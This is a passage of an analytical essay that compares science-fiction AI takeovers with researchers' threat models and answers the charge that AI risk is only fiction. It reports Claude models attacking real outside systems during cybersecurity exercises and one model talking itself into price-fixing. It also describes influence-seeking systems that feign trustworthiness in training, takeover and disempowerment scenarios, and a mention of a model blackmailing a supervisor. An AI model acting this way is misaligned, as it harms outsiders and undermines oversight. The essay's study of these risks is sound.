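But a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still do it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing during a simulated business exercise, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Unlike Thorstad's question about an outrageous plan, the exercise tested what a model would do when more ordinary wrongdoing helped it with its task.

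The same document, which Anthropic published in September 2026, concerns four more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company blames recklessness, meaning that the models kept working on the exercise even when this could harm others, and biased reasoning, in which they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real.

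Some models behaved worse than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence against this hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

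HAL is the fictional machine most like these models, since it also put an assignment ahead of the people in its way. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to avoid oversight, and in some cases they tried to abandon the task. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a capable system can do real damage without hostility, but not that it will seek power.

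The company was assessing its own products. In July it had said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but by September it thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has agreed to investigate. The assessment also left out a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

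Anthropic also examined how it had trained its models, going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding exercises designed to teach good conduct made the biased reasoning rarer. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

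The mistake in the tomato agent's reward is easy to identify, but the developer of these models could not say where their fault came from, even with the training records. The models pursued the goal they had been given, not an exotic new one, and put too little weight on everyone else. That failing is much less dramatic than Skynet's and harder to spot in advance.

### Waking up

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, and the war follows directly. Many other stories have a similar moment. "Self-aware" can mean at least three things, which need not occur together.

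*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or taste something sweet. It distinguishes this from sentience, the capacity for good or bad feelings such as pleasure and pain. Goal-directed behaviour concerns what a system does. Tarsney describes artificial agents, roughly, as systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and act in the way they believe will best achieve those goals. A system's knowledge of its situation is what it can work out about its own circumstances, for example that it is a computer program, that it is in a test or that certain people can switch it off.

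The agent translating the archive needs the second and third of these. Without a goal, it would have no reason to prefer 0.85 to 0.45, and without knowing about the switch, it could not compare them. Adding an inner life would change neither number. Conversely, a system might have rich experiences but no goals beyond the present moment, and shutting it down would then frustrate no goal. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom therefore don't depend on whether a machine can feel. Neither does Carlsmith's, which requires planning and an accurate picture of what power would achieve.

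*2001* handles this better than *The Terminator* does. A television interviewer asks Bowman whether HAL has real emotions, and Bowman replies that nobody could truthfully say. When HAL later refuses to let him back into the ship, Bowman faces the same problem whether or not HAL feels anything.

How a system uses knowledge of its situation depends on its goals, so this knowledge does not make it dangerous by itself, either. Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised it was attacking real systems, whereas Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and carried on. A model that knows it is in a test might behave well only during the test, or it might just understand its instructions better.

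Consciousness could still matter in other ways. A system that suffered might have an extra motive to resist its owners, as AM does, and people would have moral reasons to treat it differently. People's beliefs about machine consciousness could also have consequences, whether or not they are right. Fernandez and colleagues consider risks including human disempowerment and the suffering of AI systems. The worst of their four scenarios, in their view, is the one in which AI is conscious but people believe it is not.

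Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Comșa (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, notes in *AI and Consciousness* that there is no generally accepted theory of consciousness even for humans, and that different theories can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. Most experts doubt that current systems are conscious and are less sure about future ones. Asking the system does not help. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered no when Comșa asked it, but developers train models in how to answer that question, and the models learn to talk about feelings from people who have them.

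Much of the public is more willing to think that machines have minds. Comșa cites a 2025 survey by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20 percent of a representative sample of American adults said that sentient AI already exists. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, a majority of American respondents granted language models at least some possibility of conscious experience. The two results are compatible because granting that possibility is a much weaker claim than saying sentient AI exists. Such weak wording can produce high numbers for many kinds of machine. In a 2023 study by Scott and colleagues, most participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to the machines they were asked about, one of which was a robot vacuum cleaner.

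People still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things. Their answers also don't show that they expect AI to rebel, since someone may suspect that a vacuum cleaner feels something without expecting it to attack. According to Comșa, people who see a mind in a chatbot may find conversations with it more meaningful and be easier for it to manipulate. But one study found that those who attributed more consciousness to an AI were, if anything, less willing to take its advice.

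## How the takeover happens: war, hidden dependence and gradual loss of control

A machine with a reason to turn on people would still need a way to beat them. In the sequence most people know, from *The Terminator*, one machine becomes hostile at a definite moment and strikes without warning, its robots hunt the survivors, and the survivors organise and fight back. The main threat models are quite different. In one, a single system gets so far ahead that a war never starts. In another, many ordinary systems fail at about the same time. In a third, people hand over one task after another until their wishes no longer count. In a fourth, a few people use AI to seize power from the rest.

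### How far experts agree

Bengio and colleagues found no agreement among experts on how likely loss of control is. Some think even human extinction is plausible. Others consider such outcomes implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts disagree mainly about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

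In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar diagnosis by using language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The arguments included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, describe today's AI in much the same way, and neither would accept human extinction. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, so the counts don't show how common each view is.

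*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies on whether they measured what they were meant to and whether their results would carry over to real use. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on current evidence, but attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

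Experts also use the term "loss of control" differently. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. They mostly discuss passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control, in another part of their report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. An expert who thinks a machine revolt is absurd may therefore still worry about loss of control.

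### One system pulls ahead

Rapid takeover is the threat model closest to the films. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a simple version, in which a superintelligence takes over and pursues goals its makers gave it by mistake. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the idea, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

1. AI becomes good enough to do AI research.
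2. It helps to build better AI, which does the research faster.
3. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else can stop it.
4. The system's aims differ from what people want, and it acts on them.

The speed of AI progress determines whether anyone has time to respond. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Bostrom's fast takeoff from human-level to superintelligent AI lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months to years, and his slow one decades to centuries. Yudkowsky, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that if an AI can improve itself quickly, plans that rely on people restraining it will probably fail in the long run.

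Whether the second step produces an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a generation of AI takes twelve months to build its successor, and each new generation works twice as fast as the last. The next steps take six months, three months and so on, so every later generation arrives within two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to build as the one before, every step still takes twelve months. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 12, 18 and then 27 months, and progress slows. In general, when each generation works *s* times as fast and the next one is *d* times as hard to build, every step takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last, so an explosion requires *d* to stay smaller than *s*.

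Many critics expect *d* to dominate. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys their arguments, which include diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and the difficulty of telling whether a change to a system has improved it. LeCun objects separately to the third step. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long, and that people will have AI assistants to defend them, much as they have spam filters now.

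LeCun's objection partly depends on the same arithmetic, because rivals have time to catch up if each step takes a year, but a lead of a few months could be decisive if steps shrink to weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that rapid gains could stay inside a laboratory before the public or the economy felt any effect, leaving outsiders with little idea of how far ahead the laboratory was.

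Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the aims would be wrong because developers no longer write a model by hand but grow it, and don't understand how the result works inside, as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) summarise it in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that a model can be hard to understand without having a strategy of its own. This is right, but it does not show that the model is safe. They also objected that no existing system could improve itself autonomously, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported progress on automating AI research.

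*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) interprets the book's case as four claims that must all be true. Two of them are that current techniques can reach superintelligence without hitting a barrier, and that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower its overseers and escape containment. Someone who doubts either of these can reject the book's conclusion without deciding whether AI would have bad aims.

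This model begins like *The Terminator* but ends differently, because people would not have decades to organise a resistance against a system with a decisive advantage.

### Many systems fail together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to be in wide use long before a catastrophe and the trouble to begin with measurement. He rejects the image of a single malicious system surprising its creators.

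Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A city that wants less crime could train an AI system to lower the number of reported crimes. At first, the system does this by reducing crime. Later, it may find that discouraging complaints lowers the number faster. Officials can notice this and change the target. But as systems become more complicated, people need AI to find and fix the faults, and that AI also has a measurable target. Meanwhile, people are getting richer, and they may never all agree at any one time that things have gone wrong.

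The more violent part of the model concerns systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to get more responsibility. Developers who favour systems that seem trustworthy would also favour one that merely appears to be. The system would stay useful and harmless until society depended too heavily on automation to recover from a widespread failure.

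A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could then start a cascade in which a few automated systems fail, their failure puts others in conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people make further mistakes. Influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by behaving well, and people would be unable to remove them after the crisis. People could also lose control quietly, so that a general might give an order and find that nothing happens.

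In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that did not want people to undo the change, and people could not simply go back to doing the work by hand.

The model depends on influence-seeking systems being common and on developers being unable to detect them reliably, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a conspiracy. Christiano is unsure how common such systems would be, but sees some hope in the fact that developers improve systems gradually. They may get systems that roughly do the right thing before any system is clever enough to benefit from pretending. A reviewer on the same page praises the post but agrees with other commenters that it has few concrete details.

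The failures also have to be correlated, which is perhaps the hardest step to defend, because the systems that run banks, police forces and power grids have different jobs and often different makers. One system failing does not obviously give the others an opportunity, and systems with conflicting aims might get in each other's way. Correlated failures are more plausible if most of the systems are copies of a few models, because copies would tend to share faults.

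### People stop being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seeking influence. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies have to hire people and sell things to them to make money. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century.

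States also need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Because rentier states depend less on their citizens, they tend to be less responsive to them.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human work.
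2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly every role.
3. Companies and governments that insist on using people fall behind, so most of them switch.
4. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that have grown rich on AI can lobby against laws that protect human jobs, for instance.
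6. Eventually people cannot influence what happens or, in the worst case, afford land, energy and food.

An AI that does exactly what its owner asks can still contribute to gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and the product of many agents. Life might even improve for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs.

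A film-style resistance would fare badly here even if no machine outwitted it. It would have no particular machine to attack. Revolts succeed partly because soldiers refuse to fire and strikes stop the economy. An automated army would fire when ordered, and a strike would barely affect an economy that ran without human workers. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it started.

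The most serious criticism of gradual scenarios is that people would notice and fight back much earlier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios treat technology as the main actor and society as passive. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, but almost none that slows the decline. But people respond to what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and bring it down, even if it was sound. Workers who expect to lose their influence might likewise organise, vote for bans or riot while they still have it.

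Kulveit and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the pressures reinforce one another across the economy, politics and culture, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This argument is more convincing for a single company than for a whole society. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt within a year, whereas a large country can tolerate some inefficiency and could make agreements with other countries. But it would have to act before it depended too heavily on the systems it wanted to limit.

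Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, because fear of advanced AI might itself cause a major social conflict. That conflict could become a war between humans over AI.

### A few people use AI to seize power

In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues set out a model in which AI works largely as its owners intend and the danger comes from the owners. This is a human takeover, because an AI takeover by definition requires AI systems to hold the power. It belongs with the other scenarios because it exploits the same dependence on AI.

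Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpassed human experts in strategy and weapons development, and could also do the work of soldiers and officials, would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways a head of government, a general or the head of an AI company might gain this advantage. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might be secretly loyal while appearing to serve everybody, or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself. In 2002, Bostrom described a similar possibility, in which a small group forms a world government because it controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals.

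Unlike the rapid-takeover model, this model assumes that the AI obeys, and that assumption is the most open to challenge. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI has few people left to check whether the AI is really obeying. An attempted human takeover could therefore turn into an AI takeover, possibly without the leader realising. The attempt may also simply fail if courts, rival companies and other parts of the armed forces have capable AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues think that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk if people put them in place early.

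Many films have villains with private robot armies, but fewer deal with hidden loyalty. In *RoboCop* (1987), a dead policeman whom a company has rebuilt as a cyborg discovers a secret instruction that stops him from arresting the company's senior executives.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people's sense of which futures are realistic might come partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those seem more familiar. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but less entertaining to watch.

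A takeover film needs an enemy the audience can see and a fight that people might win. A rapid takeover could have a visible enemy, but the fight would end almost as soon as it started. Gradual disempowerment lasts for decades, with no one to blame and many of the characters comfortable for most of that time. A writer can avoid both problems with a war that fits into the length of a film and that either side could win.

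Bostrom's remedy is to raise one's estimate of dull possibilities and lower one's estimate of exciting ones, but it is hard to know by how much. Suppose someone considers a robot war six times as likely as a slow decline. If films have doubled that ratio, the corrected ratio is three to one and war is still more likely, but if films have multiplied it by ten, slow decline is more likely. Nobody has measured how large the effect is, and Bostrom presented the bias as a supposition. The interviews in Budapest suggest that it may be small for some people, since students who could describe a robot war in detail usually did not expect one.

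Being dull does not make a scenario likely, either, since most dull scenarios never happen. The bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that slow decline is far-fetched, but evidence for slow decline has to come from elsewhere, such as Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument.

Drama may also affect which of the researchers' scenarios readers remember. A rapid takeover is very dramatic, and readers may remember Christiano's cascade of failures more easily than the slow decline in the first half of the same post, which has no obvious climax.

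### Stories that break the pattern

The computer in *Colossus* takes over without a robot army, and resistance to it fails. Its builders sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that enemies couldn't tamper with it, and these protections later keep the builders out too. Scientists secretly try to disable its missiles, but Colossus finds out. The film ends with the computer in charge and its designer refusing to accept its rule.

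This is close to a rapid takeover, and the film shows that an audience can follow a story in which people lose. Colossus also improves quickly, and is soon exchanging mathematics with Guardian that no human can follow, but it controlled the weapons before any of this happened. In the threat model, a system gains power by becoming more capable, whereas the builders of Colossus gave it a decisive advantage on its first day.

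In *WALL-E* (2008), people have left a ruined Earth and spent seven hundred years on a starship where machines do everything. They ride in floating chairs, look at screens and can hardly walk. Nobody conquered them, and their situation resembles gradual disempowerment, except that the ship still cares for its passengers although they contribute nothing. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that arrangement to be fragile, because the passengers have no way to make the ship keep caring for them.

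The film also adds a villain. The ship's autopilot has a secret order never to return to Earth, given centuries earlier by the head of the company that built the ship. The autopilot locks up the captain, who eventually struggles to his feet and switches it off. So a film about slow decline ends with a fight against a single machine, much as the idea of good-story bias would predict. The captain's victory is easy because the autopilot has an accessible off switch and the ship can fly without it. A society that depended on thousands of connected systems would have no such switch and could not function without them.

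E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) has no such villain. People live alone in underground rooms, talk to one another through screens and rely on a worldwide Machine for food, air and music. They come to worship it. No one understands the whole Machine any more, so no one can properly repair its faults. First the music goes wrong, then the food and the beds. People complain about each fault and then get used to it, until the Machine stops and they die. Only some outcasts on the surface survive.

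Forster's story anticipates two of the threat models, although the Machine shows no sign of wanting anything and it's debatable whether it counts as AI or whether the story is about a takeover. People lose the ability to run their own world without anyone taking it from them, as in gradual disempowerment, and the final collapse resembles Christiano's cascade without the influence-seeking. Forster also makes decline interesting without a war, partly by following a mother and her rebellious son and partly by ending with a disaster. The story begins after the long period in which people became dependent.

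Some tropes resemble the threat models more than others, as the following table shows. The table includes the TechnoCore because its portals made people depend on it.

| Trope | Closest threat model | Agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine suddenly revolts (*The Terminator*) | Rapid takeover | One system gains great power before people can react | The model has no long war, and the system's lead may grow unseen |
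| A defence computer takes command (*Colossus*) | Rapid takeover | People cannot undo the handover | Colossus gets its power from its builders at the start |
| Robot soldiers | Small group seizing power | Automated forces do not refuse orders | The orders come from people |
| Everything breaks down ("The Machine Stops") | Many systems failing together | Dependence turns faults into a catastrophe | In the model, some systems also seek influence |
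| Machines do all the work (*WALL-E*) | Gradual disempowerment | People lose control while living comfortably | The ship goes on serving people it doesn't need |
| Helpful machines with a secret plan (the TechnoCore) | Gradual disempowerment | Useful services make people dependent | The model needs no plan |
| A human resistance wins (*The Terminator*) | None | People's actions affect the outcome | The best chance to act comes before AI has decisive power |

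## The charge that AI risk is only science fiction

Because takeover films and threat models overlap, some critics suspect that researchers got their worry about AI from the films and found arguments for it afterwards.

1. People worry about an AI takeover because of science fiction.
2. Beliefs that come from science fiction don't track the truth, since writers would invent machine revolts whether or not a revolt was likely.
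3. Worries that don't track the truth deserve little weight.
4. The worry about an AI takeover therefore deserves little weight.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it challenges how people came to hold a belief rather than the belief itself. It works against someone who expects a war with machines only because he has seen *The Terminator*, since his evidence is fictional. Whether it works against researchers depends on where they got their reasons and whether those reasons would still hold without the stories.

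### Fiction and theory since 1863

One of the earliest texts on machine takeover is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler sent to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand, where he was then living, and struggled with its ideas for years. In the letter, he applies Darwin's theory to machines, arguing that they improve over generations because people keep the useful ones, much as natural selection keeps the fittest animals. He adds that more people spend their lives tending machines every day. Butler concludes that machines will one day rule, and will probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since they will still need human help to reproduce.

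Butler ends his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved. The letter is partly a joke (it imagines steam engines courting), but its argument has premises that a reader can dispute, and it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to *The Terminator*. Butler only later put the idea into his novel *Erewhon*, which Turing referred to in 1951. Turing also had a reason that did not depend on the novel's plot, since he expected that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012).

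I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, developed this into the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could start the cycle of improvement that the rapid-takeover model assumes. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

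That remark supports the critics, but Good's account of what prompted the paper does not. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports a 1996 interview in which Good credited his reading about artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Barrat dates the request to 1960, but Good had already described an "explosion" that could lead to Utopia or to human extermination in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). In the 1965 paper, he also predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and neural networks now lead the field.

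Good originally thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", and he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

The Chessprogramming wiki lists both Good and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, as advisers on *2001*. Minsky's influence on HAL's behaviour seems to have been slight. In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *Death in Sri Lanka of visionary* (2008), he says that Kubrick told him nothing about what HAL would do. They discussed how well HAL might speak, and Minsky helped to redesign HAL's interior and the mechanical arms of the ship's pods. HAL's murders are therefore not a scientific forecast just because the film had famous advisers. Minsky later wrote a novel about AI with Harry Harrison, *The Turing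 Option* (1992), which is listed in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minsky, Marvin*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote novels, combined the two roles most fully. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion but left out the lines about science fiction, although he cited novelists elsewhere. He suggested that novelists may have felt the change first, because when they tried to write specific stories about what technology would do, they increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future".

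Readers can assess some of Vinge's arguments without any knowledge of fiction. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every year the prisoner spent thinking, the masters would have about half a minute. Vinge concludes that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom, and that physically confining a superhuman AI is therefore impractical. A critic could reply that the masters might refuse to act on advice they didn't understand, or that the AI might not be so fast.

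The first premise of the charge is therefore only partly true. Fiction helped sustain interest in the subject and probably influenced which questions researchers asked, but researchers also drew on evolutionary theory, wartime computing and neural networks. Many have rejected the best-known plot outright. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation for research on AI risk, called the idea of a resentful "robot rebellion" the stuff of science fiction. Eden complains that some critics still attribute film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from such plots.

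### The genetic fallacy and independent evidence

Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Dismissing the physicist Leo Szilard's fear of nuclear weapons as science fiction would have been an example. In 1932 Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy cities. A year later he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and he kept his patent secret partly because the novel had made him aware of the danger. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, but the danger was real.

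This one case doesn't show that fictional dangers usually turn out to be real. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which never happened. Physics, above all the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, gave people reason to take the atomic bomb seriously. Learning that a belief came from a novel removes one reason for holding it, but isn't a reason to think it false. The person who held it has to judge it on other evidence, as they would if they had never read the novel.

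Critics may fairly ask for such evidence. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This objection doesn't depend on where the worry came from. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods might take longer to develop than the systems they are for. That is a reason to start early, but it isn't evidence that the systems will be dangerous. (Their survey also sorts the sceptics' objections by "type of mistaken thinking", which rather prejudges the matter.)

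Littman's comparison was more convincing in 2015 than it is today, because researchers can now study capable AI agents directly. The shutdown experiments and the 2026 break-ins by Claude models and OpenAI's agents are independent evidence that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not intend, and the break-ins show that such behavior can affect outsiders. This evidence supports some steps of a threat model such as Carlsmith's much better than others, since no incident has shown a system gaining lasting power over people.

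Language models learn from text that includes takeover stories, so a model that blackmails a fictional supervisor may be continuing a familiar plot. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that any goal-directed system would act the same way, although a model that copied a villain could still do harm. The break-ins are harder to explain this way because they happened during cybersecurity exercises rather than in a scene about a machine facing death.

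### What the critics get right

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News that technology executives who try to imagine a superintelligence end up describing their own companies. Elon Musk had given the example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, keeps improving itself and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that companies already behave like this, pursuing growth or market share whatever the harm to everyone else. In his view, both the imagined machine and the companies lack what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

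Nobody has tested this explanation of why executives worry, and even if it is right, the worry could still be justified. Corporations can do great damage without malice, even though they consist of people with consciences and have to answer to courts. An AI system with a badly chosen goal and fewer restraints might do more damage.

Chiang's point about insight is a stronger challenge, since people naturally expect a brilliant machine to notice that its goal is absurd. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that notices this and pursues the goal anyway. The Claude model that reasoned its way into price-fixing, the kind of corporate misconduct Chiang had in mind, is a small example of knowledge failing to change behaviour.

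Some AI experts share his priorities. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) included a question about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk. One respondent thought the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. The two answers are compatible, because a company could misuse AI today and lose control of a more capable system later.

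The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on the movements behind the field. In a 2024 paper they group seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) expand as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. On their account, people who promise a paradise and people who warn of extinction have much the same picture of the future.

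Shared beliefs like these can distort a field. Donors may pay for work on extinction and neglect other harms, and researchers from similar backgrounds may overlook the same objections. But a critic still has to say which step of an argument is wrong. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. They argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against, as a bridge or a drug does. They therefore recommend building AI for specific tasks, which someone who fears a takeover could easily support.

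In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critique of AI speculation, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) accepts that science fiction can provide metaphors and thought experiments but denies that it can provide valid forecasts. He thinks it can make certain ideas seem established "regardless of their validity" and crowd out alternatives. He also argues that we have no precise definition of intelligence with which to measure a superintelligence, and no earlier cases against which to check predictions of one. These are equally good reasons to distrust precise probabilities and to distrust confidence that nothing will happen.

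Grba also suspects the motives of AI companies, which warn that AGI could be catastrophic and then suggest that only leading companies with strong internal controls should have a licence to build it. A company's warning is weak evidence by itself, because the company could gain from it, but that doesn't discredit everyone who gives a similar warning. Hinton, for example, has said he left Google mainly so he could criticise the industry freely.

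Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument concerns power as a means, not as a final goal. Grba gets this important point wrong when he objects that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose".

Bareis and colleagues provide the best evidence that film-like thinking has entered academic work. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. Many made bold claims with little support, and discussion of infrastructure, politics and corporate power was scarce. A considerable proportion linked loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, much as *Terminator 2* links it to Skynet becoming self-aware. One article predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, and another used the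 arrival of machine self-consciousness to divide the short term from the long term.

The review is weaker evidence against the threat models themselves. Bareis and colleagues limited their sample to indexed journals to select for quality, but they acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate. Christiano's account, for instance, was a blog post. The search for papers also ended before the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The review shows that much of the journal literature was poor, but that doesn't mean the better arguments fail.

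### Whether the worry distracts from present harms

Some critics object that talk of an AI takeover draws attention away from more urgent problems, which could be true even if the worry is well founded. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Critics who agree usually point to biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Whether talk of takeover has this effect can be tested without deciding how likely a takeover is.

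*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

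Participants then judged whether AI could cause different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be, depending on the experiment. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

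| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
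| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

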